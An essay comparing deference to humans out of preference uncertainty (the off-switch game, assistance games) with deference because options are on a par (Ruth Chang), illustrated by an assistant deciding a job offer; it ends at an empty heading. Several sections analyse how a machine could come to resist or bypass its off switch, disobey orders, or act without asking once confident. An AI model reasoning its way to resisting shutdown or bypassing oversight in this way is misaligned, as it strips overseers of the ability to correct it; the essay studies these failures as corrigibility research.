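# Deferring to humans because of uncertainty versus because of incommensurability

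## Two reasons to leave a choice to a human

An AI system defers when it leaves a choice to a human, or lets a human overrule it, although it could have acted alone. For example, it might ask its user before sending a payment, or leave its off switch within the user's reach. Computer scientists have mostly argued that a well-designed system would defer because it is uncertain about people's preferences, and a person's choice reveals some of them. Philosophers who study hard choices describe a different situation, in which neither option is better than the other and there is no preference to discover. Someone still has to choose, and Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, holds that it should be the person. Either reason can lead a system to stop and ask, so the two are easy to confuse.

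### Mara's choice

Mara has been offered a job abroad, and she has authorized an AI assistant to accept or decline it for her. The work abroad is more exciting, but her friends live near her current job. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang imagines technology soon helping people make career decisions, among others, and she doubts that any government could limit machines to an advisory role.

In version one, Mara has a preference, but the assistant does not know what it is. Suppose she would rather go. She has told no one, and someone who would rather stay could just as easily have written her messages.

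In version two, Mara and the assistant both know all the facts about the two jobs, including the pay, the hours, the colleagues and how often she could fly home. Neither the job abroad nor the one at home is better for her. A small pay rise in either job, say a thousand euros a year, would not make that job the better one.

The assistant might reasonably write to Mara and wait for an answer in either version. Her answer reveals what she already preferred only in version one, because in version two she had no preference between the jobs before she answered.

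### What a utility function assumes

Version one fits the standard theory of rational choice, which describes a person's preferences with a utility function. The function assigns a higher number to an option the person prefers more. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the textbook case of a shopper who takes 3 apples and 4 oranges when 5 apples and 2 oranges were equally affordable. Any function that gives the first bundle the higher number represents this preference, and the number need not measure a feeling. For Mara, we can set the number for staying at zero and call the number for the job abroad U. She would rather go if U is above zero and stay if it is below, so the assistant in version one needs to know only the sign of U.

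Such a function can describe all of a person's preferences only if they are complete, meaning that for any two options, either one is better or the two are exactly equal. This is because the function assigns each option a number, and for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are the same.

The assumption fails in version two because no assignment of single numbers fits Mara's preferences. She prefers neither job to the other, so a utility function would have to give both the same number. She prefers the job abroad with the extra thousand euros to the same job without it, so the improved job needs a higher number than the original, and therefore a higher number than staying. But she doesn't prefer the improved job to staying.

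Much AI research still assumes completeness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) finds this assumption in several methods of learning from people, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. These methods treat a person as approximately maximising a single numerical reward. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that the assumption already enters with the data, because an annotator who sees two answers has to choose one and cannot reply that she finds them incomparable. In version two, an assistant built this way can only treat the jobs as tied or treat U as a number it has yet to learn, which would mistake version two for version one.

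According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality does not require completeness. Most decision theorists want a weaker condition, that a person with gaps in her preferences can fill them without breaking the other rules, in particular transitivity (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C). Mara meets this condition. She could rank the job abroad above staying, or staying above the job abroad, with or without the rise on either side. Both rankings respect her insistence on more pay over less in the same job. The difficulty for the assistant is that nothing in Mara's preferences favours one ranking over the other.

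### The small-improvement test

Two options are unranked when neither is better and they are not equal. Many authors call such options incommensurable. Unranked and equal options both leave a person without a preference, so philosophers use the small-improvement test to tell them apart. If slightly improving one option does not make it better than the other, the two were not equal.

The idea is older than its name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh, revised June 2025) finds a hint of it in the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 work. It also describes the philosopher Joseph Raz's 1986 example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Mara's case is even closer to one in *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002), which adds $1,000 to a legal career and compares it with a career in philosophy. Applied to Mara's jobs, the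 argument runs as follows.

1. Neither job is better for Mara than the other.
2. The job abroad with an extra thousand euros is better for her than the job abroad without it.
3. The job abroad with the extra thousand is still not better for her than her present job.
4. Suppose the two original jobs were exactly equal. Whatever is better than one of them would then be better than the other, so by step 2 the improved job abroad would be better than her present job. Step 3 rules this out, so the original jobs are not equal.

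Steps 1 and 4 together rule out all three of the usual relations. If two options were exactly equal, any improvement to one, however small, would make it the better option. For example, if Mara had two offers of the same post from the same employer, in identical offices on the same street, and did not care which office she worked in, an extra thousand euros on either offer would settle the choice.

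A rise on one side is enough to rule out equality, provided that step 1 is true. Version two mentions a rise on both sides because the two judgments together make step 1 unnecessary as a separate premise. If the job abroad were better, it would still be better with extra pay, and the same is true of staying. So if neither improved job is better than the other job in its original form, neither original was better and they were not equal. This protects the argument if Mara gets the first comparison wrong, but not if she misjudges the improved jobs as well.

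Chang also gives an abstract form of the argument that relies on no verdict about a particular pair. At a high enough salary, the job abroad is clearly better than staying, and at a low enough salary it is clearly worse. Suppose the salary falls from the first level to the second one euro at a time. If a single euro can never take the job from better to worse, there must be some salary at which it is neither. The jobs can't be exactly equal there, because then fifty cents more would make the job abroad better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single euro would take it from better to worse. At that salary, then, the jobs are unranked. The argument looks suspiciously like the puzzle of the heap, in which taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but Chang argues in a separate part of her paper that it does not rely on vagueness in the same way.

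The salary ladder also shows why the improvement has to be small. The options in version two are unranked, but a very large rise could still make the job abroad better. If the assistant learned that the offer was ten times the salary, it might have no hard choice to pass on.

Throughout the test, "better" must mean a better job for Mara, all things considered. If it came to mean "better paid" partway through, the rise would settle the comparison and the test would show nothing. Chang calls whatever fixes the meaning a "covering consideration", and she allows it to be just a list of everything that matters in the choice.

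In some choices, the person choosing seems to know everything she needs to, so stipulating that everyone knows all the facts is less artificial than it may look. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, describes someone who tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds that neither tastes better to her. Adding whipped cream makes the pie taste better to her, but still not better than the sorbet. It is hard to see what fact she could be missing about how the two taste to her. *Hard Choices* also gives a more serious example with the same structure, in which a patient must accept either severe pain for a week or a medium-grade headache for a year. The stipulation is less realistic for careers than for desserts, because a person can be badly wrong about which job would suit her, but version two assumes that Mara is not wrong about this.

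### Different values, ranked options

In the sense that matters for Mara, two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Andersson and Hsieh use the word this way, and Wang calls incommensurability "a relation among options, not among objectives". The word can wrongly suggest that the trouble lies with the values, as if excitement and friendship could not go on one scale and every choice between them had to be hard. This is partly because people use the word differently. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, would keep it for abstract values that lack a common unit of measurement, and would use "incomparable" for options.

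Options that serve very different values can still have an obvious ranking. Chang observes that no unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, yet the achievement plainly contributes more to a person's well-being. Similarly, if Mara's job abroad were exciting but lasted only two weeks, and taking it meant giving up a post she could never get back, staying would be better for her, even though excitement and friendship would differ in kind as much as before.

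Wang makes the same argument with fruit. One bundle has 3 apples and 4 oranges, and another has 1 apple and 7 oranges. One shopper may be exactly indifferent between them, so adding an orange to either bundle decides the choice. Another may have no preference and still have none after the orange is added. Apples and oranges differ in the same way for both shoppers, but only the second shopper's bundles are unranked, so a difference in values isn't enough to make options unranked. It may not be necessary either, since the sorbet and the pie are unranked even though they are compared only on how good they taste.

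An assistant therefore cannot identify hard choices by checking whether a choice involves several objectives. Nearly every choice that matters does, including many in which a person has a clear preference and would be annoyed to be asked.

### Parity, and a dispute over what exists

Calling two options unranked only rules out some ways they could be related. Chang thinks that in many such cases the options are still comparable and stand in a fourth relation, besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. *Hard Choices* explains parity by the difference in value between two options. When one is better, the difference favours it, and when they are equal, the difference is zero. When they are on a par, there is a real difference that favours neither.

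Unlike equality, parity is not transitive. In the test, the improved job abroad is on a par with staying, and staying is on a par with the original job abroad, but the two versions of the job abroad are not on a par with each other, because one pays more.

Philosophers disagree about whether unranked options exist. Some think that one of Mara's jobs must be better, or the two exactly equal, and that she cannot tell which. Wang rejects this view and describes it as a minority position. Others, including John Broome, think that "better" is vague and that cases like Mara's are borderline. Those who accept that the jobs are unranked disagree about whether they are on a par or cannot be compared at all; "unranked" here covers both. If the first group is right, version two is impossible, and any assistant that believes it is in version two is actually in version one.

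### The two rationales

The evidence rationale for deference is that the human's choice carries information about a preference the system is unsure of. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or let a human decide whether it goes ahead, and calculates what the robot gains by leaving the decision to her. The paper attributes the robot's incentive to defer to its uncertainty about what the human wants and the assumption that she is good at choosing it. Version one meets both conditions if Mara knows what she wants, because the assistant cannot tell the sign of U and she will say yes when U is positive.

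One reason to defer is that nothing ranks the options, so the human's choice decides which to take. Ruth Chang mentions machines that are uncertain of their reward function and learn it by observing people, but she recommends a machine that recognises hard choices and brings in a human. In a 2024 talk, reported in The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values*, she presented this as a fourth possible output for AI, beyond better, worse and equally good, in which case the machine hands over the decision. She explained in an interview for Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) that a person can commit herself to one of two options on a par and thereby gain a new reason for it, which no machine can do for her.

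Either reason can apply without the other. In version one, Mara's preference already ranks the jobs, so her choice doesn't settle anything in this sense. In version two, her reply can't tell the assistant how she ranks the jobs, because she has no ranking. The assistant may well be uncertain which job she will name, but that is uncertainty about what she will do, and it would remain even if the assistant knew all her preferences.

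Asking Mara and waiting for her answer is only one way to defer. The assistant could instead accept the job and give her a week to withdraw, or draft the answer it predicts she would give and send it unless she objects. After one such answer, it might treat the next offer from abroad the same way or ask her each time. Which of these does each reason support, and under what conditions?

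## Deferring because the human's choice is evidence

Computer scientists usually study the evidence rationale with an assistance game, a model in which a machine tries to satisfy preferences that only the human knows. The two players share a payoff, but the machine has to learn what it is by watching the human or asking her. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) compares this to telling a machine to maximise whatever utility function someone has sealed in an envelope. In version one of Mara's choice, the envelope contains U, the value to her of the job abroad when staying counts as zero.

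Two groups of researchers developed the assistance game model independently, according to *The Oversight Game* (2025). One group called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a name some papers still use. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) repeat an argument for preferring it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which separates learning what people want from acting on it. A machine in an assistance game does both with a single policy, so it can have a reason to stop and ask. Most of the theory uses very small examples, but in 2025 the AssistanceZero system assisted a partner in Minecraft who could have any of more than 10^400 goals.

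### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the assistance game to a single decision. If the robot acts at once, the human gets a payoff of U, and if it switches itself off, she gets zero. If it tells her its plan and waits, she either lets it go ahead and gets U, or switches it off and gets zero. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. For Mara's assistant, acting means accepting the job and switching off means declining it, so the payoffs are as follows.

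| Assistant's move | If Mara would say no | If Mara would say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept at once | U | U |
| Write to Mara and wait | 0 | U |
| Decline at once | 0 | 0 |

The model assumes that the human cannot write down her utility function for the assistant, that the game is played once, and that asking has no downside. It also assumes that her answer depends on U. If Mara answered by tossing a coin, waiting would give the assistant an average of U and zero, which is never more than the larger of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about lightning. A robot has no reason to welcome lightning that switches it off at random, but it does have reason to welcome a person who switches it off only when its plan is bad for her.

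### Why asking never loses

Suppose the human never errs. She says yes when U is zero or more and no when it is negative, so waiting always gives her the larger of U and zero. A robot that doesn't wait must choose the same option whatever U is, so the best it can achieve on average is the larger of E[U] (the average value of U) and zero.

Whatever U turns out to be, the larger of U and zero is at least U, and it is at least zero. Its average must therefore be at least E[U] and at least zero:

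E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

In words, the expected value of the better option is at least the value of the option that is better in expectation. The two sides differ whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. If the robot would otherwise have acted, asking lets the human stop it when U is negative, and if it would otherwise have switched itself off, asking lets her have it act when U is positive.

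Suppose the job abroad is worth 10 to Mara with probability 0.6 and minus 8 with probability 0.4. If the assistant accepts at once, the average value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8, and if it declines, the value is 0. If it writes to her, she accepts in the good case and declines in the bad one, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. This is 3.2 more than accepting at once, because writing to her avoids a 0.4 chance of a loss of 8.

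That gain is the value of information, meaning how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the agent learns a fact first. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) sets out the general theorem, which I. J. Good proved in 1967. If an agent maximises expected utility, can learn something for free and is certain to update its beliefs correctly, it never expects to do worse by learning before it chooses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their own result as exactly analogous.

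The theorem applies even to a machine that is nearly sure it is right. In Neth's version of an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure that she would want the room. Booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5, so Rob should still ask, though the advantage is small.

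### Mistaken answers

Mara might give the wrong answer because she misread the offer or was having a bad day. Suppose she does so with probability e, whichever job she would rather have. The good case now contributes 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10, because she sometimes turns down a job she wants. The bad case contributes 0.4 × e × (−8), because she sometimes accepts one she doesn't want. The total is 6 − 9.2e. Accepting at once is worth 2.8, so asking is better only if e is below about 0.35. Ordinary human error should be less frequent than that, so it is not much of a threat to deference here.

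*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that this kind of calculation works for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. The paper models a fallible human as someone who, with some probability, perfectly pursues the opposite of her own interests. The robot's best move then depends on only five numbers: the chance that U is at least zero, the average of U when it is at least zero and when it is negative, and the chance that the human answers correctly in each case.

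The last two numbers can differ, and for Mara the difference matters. If her only mistake is to refuse a job she would rather take, asking yields 6 − 6e, which beats accepting until e passes about 0.53. If her only mistake is to accept a job she would rather refuse, asking yields 6 − 3.2e. This never falls below 2.8, the value of accepting without asking, because at worst she says yes every time, and the assistant would have accepted those jobs anyway.

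Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model of error, in which people slip more often when little is at stake. The chance that the human approves is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here C is the chance that the human overrides the robot's best guess, and S is the average rate at which her chance of approving rises with U. The first term is what the robot gains because her overrides depend on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if her overrides were unrelated to U. If the robot has no uncertainty, only the loss remains. The paper's example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

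The table shows how this works for Mara as the assistant becomes surer that she would rather go. The payoffs of 10 and −8 stay the same.

| Chance she would rather go | Accept at once | Ask, if she never errs | Gain from asking | Error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.80 | 6.00 | 3.20 | 35% |
| 0.80 | 6.40 | 8.00 | 1.60 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 9.10 | 9.50 | 0.40 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 9.82 | 9.90 | 0.08 | 0.8% |

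An error rate that hardly matters in the first row is more than enough to end deference in the last row. Similarly, if the chance that Alice's answer misrepresents what she wants is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking the hotel without asking. Neth points out that a bad phone line could cause such an error, as could a lie, or self-deception, which is harder to fix. For any error rate above zero, there is some level of confidence at which the machine stops deferring.

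Rob still satisfies every condition of Good's theorem, so it should still value what Alice has to say. Neth resolves the puzzle by separating learning from deferring. An agent that learns hears the human's answer and then chooses freely, while an agent that defers must follow it. Good's theorem gives a machine a reason to listen to the answer, but not necessarily a reason to obey it. If Mara errs 40% of the time, for example, deferring yields 2.32, less than the 2.8 from accepting the job without asking. Suppose the assistant asks but keeps the final choice, and she says no. There is a 0.24 chance that she would rather go and says no by mistake, and an equal chance that she would rather stay and says so. The job is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 on average, so the assistant accepts it despite her answer.

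One reply is that this is how a good assistant should behave. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that infers what its owner wants from a series of orders. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if its owner is perfectly rational. Otherwise it can do better for her by sometimes disobeying, as a self-driving car does when it stops a child from accidentally switching it to manual driving. Neth accepts that Rob is being rational by its own standards. But whether Rob defers now depends on its prior, the beliefs it started with, and these are presumably as hard to get right as a utility function. The off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to make a machine defer without anyone having to get such details right.

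Designers can't avoid the problem by keeping the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy reading of its customer's preferences. Making the robot less certain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to wait, but past a certain point it also became less useful. Its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

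### The price of asking

Questions also take up time and attention. If a message burdens Mara by c, in the same units as U, then asking an error-free Mara yields 6 − c, and the assistant should ask only if c is below 3.2. In the last row of the table, it should ask only if c is below 0.08, and opening the message might burden her more than that.

In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) examine the assumption that asking the human is no burden, along with the assumptions that the human is rational and that the game happens only once. "Corrigible" is the field's word for a machine that lets people correct it or shut it down. They imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. This robot would never do anything unwelcome, but it would be useless. A robot that weighs the burden of a question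 against the value of the answer will sometimes act without asking. Freedman and Gleave are unsure whether to call this a failure, since the robot would still stop if someone told it to.

Playing the game repeatedly causes a different problem. Suppose there are 100 rounds and the robot can propose two actions. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut down. If this were the only round, the robot would have no reason to refuse, because it has just learned that the action is bad. But with 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing for a moment and then propose the second action. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If she still says "off", the robot can infer that nothing it might propose is worth doing.

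This works only if she can judge the proposals, and plans that run over many rounds are hard to judge. The robot could ask about one small step at a time, but then longer plans would require more questions. Small steps can also be hard to judge. A reader's comment under the authors' post gives the example of bits sent over an internet connection, which nobody could sensibly approve one by one. In the authors' favour, their disobedient robots mostly pause or wait for more information, and rarely go ahead with the plan the human has just rejected.

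### Fully updated deference

Rising confidence does no harm if the machine is right. Once the assistant knows for certain that Mara would rather go, accepting the job leads to the same result as asking her, so a perfect prediction of her answer would be as good as the answer. The best-known objection to the evidence rationale concerns a machine that becomes confident of something false.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an AI that is considering three candidate utility functions and thinks that people know which is correct. It starts to act on the first and sees its programmers moving towards the off switch, which is good evidence that the first function is wrong. The AI could guess between the other two or compromise between them. But if they call for very different actions, it might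 do better to let itself be shut down, because the programmers will go on to pursue the right one. So far, this is the same argument as in the off-switch game.

But the AI could also stay on, learn everything it can from people, and then act on what it has learned. By its own standard this is better than being shut down, because it gets the programmers' information and can use it more effectively than they would. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist the off switch even before it learns anything more.

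Astral Codex Ten illustrates the danger with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, so it has a reason to ask humans. Once it learns the answer, it has no reason to consult them further, even though they never wanted the paperclips. The example is extreme, but the post argues that the same reasoning applies to an AI whose goal is only slightly wrong.

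In the original game, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. They warn that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In Mara's case, the assistant could read ten years of her messages instead of writing to her, and then accept the job. She loses little if it interprets the messages correctly. But if it has learned to give weight to excitement and none to friends, it could accept a job she would have vetoed had it asked her.

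MIRI's article considers an AI that believes it can learn nothing more from watching people. Such an AI would also learn nothing from seeing them reach for the switch, so it would have no reason to let them use it. If no observation could settle its remaining uncertainty, it averages over the possibilities and behaves as though it had one fixed utility function.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026) shows that a machine can remain uncertain about which of two goals a human has even after watching her make a perfectly rational choice. Suppose the machine starts with even odds, and her action is the only best one under the first goal but one of two equally good ones under the second. She would certainly choose it if she had the first goal, and would choose it half the time if she had the second, so the machine should now give the first goal a probability of two thirds. By MIRI's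 argument, the remaining uncertainty is a reason to keep deferring only if her next decision could distinguish between the goals.

Russell, who founded the Berkeley centre where much of this work began, replied to Astral Codex Ten's account, and Yudkowsky answered. Russell argued that it is far easier to specify a method for learning human values than to specify the values themselves. He compared this to writing a correct algorithm for square roots, which is real progress even without computing the root of a particular trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that this did not solve the off-switch problem, because if the method leads to the wrong values, the AI will pursue them even though the method was meant to learn human values. Russell also maintained that the AI would let itself be switched off for the original reasons, since its beliefs start out weak and converge only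 gradually.

Each of them seems to be right about a different machine, depending on how well the machine models people. If its initial beliefs allow for what people actually want, and it interprets their behaviour correctly, it will gradually learn what they want and will value their corrections until it does. Otherwise, more evidence only makes it more confident in its mistake.

### A wrong model of the human

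Milli and colleagues tested what happens when that model has too few or too many features. Their simulated robot chose among ten actions by estimating how much its owner cared about the features of each. When the model lacked features she cared about, the robot obeyed her less than it should have, and she could be worse off than with a robot that followed every order. When the model included extra features that didn't matter to her, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but it still served her better than one that followed every order. They conclude that designers should err towards a model that is too complex.

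Missing features are worse. Suppose Mara's assistant models jobs by their pay, hours and excitement but leaves out friends. When she turns down a job that is better on all three, nothing in its model can explain her answer, so it has to treat the answer as a mistake. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot of this type follows an order only if some setting of its estimates would justify it.

The proposed repair uses this fact. For a trial period, such as the first ten orders, the robot obeys every order. It also treats each order as if it were the first and checks whether its model can explain it. If the model fails to explain too many orders, the robot concludes that the model is missing something and keeps obeying. In simulations, this check helped when the model was missing features and did no harm when it wasn't.

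*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a fault that the check would miss. Suppose the robot cannot tell two actions apart, one good and one bad, and records both under the same name. The human orders the good one every time and the robot predicts her orders perfectly, but when the trial period ends it carries out the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will never shut down when told to.

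Carey's main example is a simpler programming error, a wrong sign. In Mara's case, such an error could drop the minus sign in front of the 8. The assistant would then think the job is worth 10 if she has one sort of preference and 8 if she has the other. It would still be uncertain which she has, but it would accept the job either way, so her answer couldn't improve its decision. If it thought she might say no by mistake, asking could only make things worse.

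In Carey's game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is actually worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both numbers are above 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human says. She therefore loses 50 in 5% of all games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, and she can never win more than 2 in any game, so she should expect to lose overall whatever orders she gives. Letting her order a shutdown does not help, because the faulty robot evaluates that order using the same wrong numbers.

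Hard-wiring the robot to obey shutdown orders helps. The human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else, which gives her 1 in nine games out of ten and 0 in the tenth, an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the point where the order would reach it if it can find a way around. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down too. Compensating it for exactly what it would lose makes it indifferent, so even the slightest benefit from avoiding the switch would lead it to do so.

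None of this contradicts the original theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs and reward model are correct. Carey objects that an off switch is meant for cases where such assumptions have failed. He would prefer a small shutdown module that people could check line by line and that would work even if the rest of the system were badly wrong. The value-learning part would need to have no incentive to remove the module. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but does not supply one.

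### Private information

Everything so far has assumed that the human knows whatever the machine knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption but keep the shared payoff and the perfectly rational human. In their example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the code it has obtained is for. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code has a payoff of zero, and running it has these payoffs.

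| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff from running the code is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is 2. This gives an overall payoff of 1. The payoff rises to 7/4 if the AI runs old code without asking, since old code can at worst fail harmlessly, and asks only about new code. This works partly because she can then infer that the code is new whenever the AI asks. So an AI should sometimes act without asking her, even if it shares her goals and she never errs.

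The off-switch game is an extreme case. Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to what the human already knows, and that it never needs to defer if the human's observations add nothing to what it knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI asks about every piece of code when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the best policy has the AI run one type of code without asking. They can then avoid the single worst outcome and run the code in every other case, but only if the AI asks less often.

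Mara's assistant can tell her about the contract when it writes to her. Garber and colleagues confirm that an AI able to pass on everything it has observed can again always defer without loss. But when the AI can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more possible message can turn an AI that always defers into one that almost never does.

The AI bypasses the human only when doing so raises the payoff that they share. The authors still see a reason to worry, because a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about, so she might reject a policy that is optimal by that measure.

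### Other decision theories

Neth also questions whether a machine would value information. Good's theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility, but some decision theories allow an agent to give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Such an agent may turn down free information because it might be misleading. In the extreme case, an assistant considers only the worst possible outcome. If there is any chance that Mara will say yes by mistake, asking her could lead to −8, whereas declining the job guarantees 0, so the assistant declines without asking. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers can also have reasons to avoid information.

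The theorem also requires an agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an approximation isn't good enough. Neth cites his earlier result that an agent with any doubt about how it will update can face situations in which it should refuse free information. A sensible machine would have such doubts, since it is a physical system that can malfunction.

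A natural response, which a referee put to Neth, is to build only machines that maximise expected utility. Neth calls this reasonable but thinks it has a drawback, because many people care about risk and would want their assistants to do the same. He replies to the suggestion that deference might fail only rarely by saying that one failure could be serious if the action is irreversible, and that misleading answers are common anyway. He doubts that a proof can guarantee deference, because the assumptions needed to prove that a machine will always defer may not hold for real machines. He leaves open that a machine like Rob might defer nearly all the time.

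Benavoli and colleagues recast the off-switch problem as a signalling game, beginning with *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). In this game, the robot has to estimate the human's utilities from preferences she has expressed.

### Doubt about the machine's own values

A machine can also be uncertain about itself. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic tells its Claude models to put safety first when their aims conflict, which generally means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

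This uncertainty differs from the one in the off-switch game. Mara's assistant could be sure, and correct, that she would rather go, while its developers still had reason to worry about what else it had learned to value. Her answer about the job would not reassure them. And if the assistant misinterprets what people tell it, asking her more questions won't fix that.

MIRI's article ends with the difficulty of turning this doubt into a calculation that a machine could perform. A machine that learned that its conclusions were wrong in some particular way would normally correct them and trust the corrected version. To defer because of this doubt, it would have to expect its reasoning to go wrong even after accounting for that expectation, and to conclude that people would do better without it. The article suggests that unusual decision theories might represent such a belief, but it does not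 produce such a theory.

Others have stopped trying to derive deference from uncertainty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives a machine five utility functions and ranks deference and keeping the off switch available above its task, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh them. Such a machine would defer to Mara even if her answer gave it no information. Nayebi proves that it is corrigible in a single round of Garber and colleagues' version of the game, where an ordinary assistant would sometimes bypass the human. *The Oversight Game* also does without uncertainty about preferences, and analyzes when a limited supply of human oversight is best used.

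## Deferring because the human's choice settles the matter

In version two of Mara's choice, neither job is better for her, so any reason the assistant has to leave the choice to her must depend on what her choice does. Philosophers disagree about what it does. Ruth Chang thinks Mara can make one job better for her by committing to it. Joseph Raz thinks her reasons permit either job and her will selects one. Others think she can only pick, as if by tossing a coin.

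### How a commitment creates a reason

In *Hard Choices*, Chang distinguishes two sources of reasons. "Given" reasons come from facts outside a person's will, such as the excitement of the work abroad or the nearness of Mara's friends. "Will-based" reasons come from the will itself.

1. Her given reasons run out. They all still count, but the two jobs are on a par, so together they favour neither.
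2. She commits to one job by putting her will behind some feature of it, say the excitement.
3. Her commitment gives her a new reason to go. It concerns the same fact as before, that the work is exciting, but this fact is now a reason twice over: once because excitement is good for her, and once because she has chosen to stand for it.
4. Counting both kinds of reason, she may now have most reason to go, in which case the job abroad has become the better one for her.

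Chang used a romantic example at an Oxford colloquium in February 2025. According to Michael Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Harry may be on a par with Tom and Dick until you commit to him, and your commitment then makes him the best person for you to spend your life with.

Unlike a promise, a commitment doesn't require another person's acceptance, so Mara can commit without telling anyone. She can also withdraw her commitment a moment later, though by then she may have done something harder to undo, such as resigning from her present job.

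If Mara commits before she replies, then by the time she writes she already prefers the job abroad and the assistant does not know it, as in version one. Her message is evidence of that preference. On the settling rationale, the assistant could not have found the preference in her old messages, however well it read them, because she had only just formed it.

Chang's case for this power begins with the claim that committing to something is more than believing, wanting or planning it, because it involves willing a fact to be a reason. Anyone who does this presupposes that it can succeed, much as someone who stipulates a word's meaning presupposes that the word can come to have that meaning. Chang finds it implausible that commitments merely trigger reasons already provided for by some general rule, as promises do. So if commitments change our reasons, they must be the source of the new ones.

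The argument is conditional, so someone who thinks that commitments don't change our reasons can accept every step. Chang also appeals to freedom. If all reasons were given, being rational would mean finding out what they required and doing it, and people would have no part in determining what they had most reason to do. This consequence counts against the standard view, but people who think of reasons as something to discover may be willing to accept it.

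### Could a will justify anything?

In Chang's view, given reasons limit what the will can do. Will-based reasons can decide a choice only when the given reasons are on a par. If staying were clearly better for Mara, she could not reverse this by committing to the job abroad. This limit is Chang's reply to a problem she herself raises against followers of Kant who trace all practical reasons to the will. If Mara can give herself a reason to go abroad by standing behind the excitement, a murderer could presumably do the same for murder. But the given reasons for and against murder are far from being on a par, so the murderer's will could not decide the choice.

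The reply seems good, but it makes the settling rationale depend on the options really being unranked. If an assistant wrongly told Mara that her jobs were on a par, it would be inviting her to settle the matter by choosing when her reasons already favored one job.

Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, doubt that commitments are so neatly limited to options that are on a par. They compare commitments with promises and with the binding decisions of a meeting, and call the ability to make any of them a "normative power", meaning the power to create reasons or duties by an act of will. People also use such powers when their options are not on a par, as when they promise to do what they already had good reason to do, or sometimes what they had good reason not to do. Chang can answer that a promise works through a given reason to keep one's word,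 so it shows little about commitments. But she must then explain why people also seem to commit themselves to spouses and causes that they already thought were best.

### Drifting

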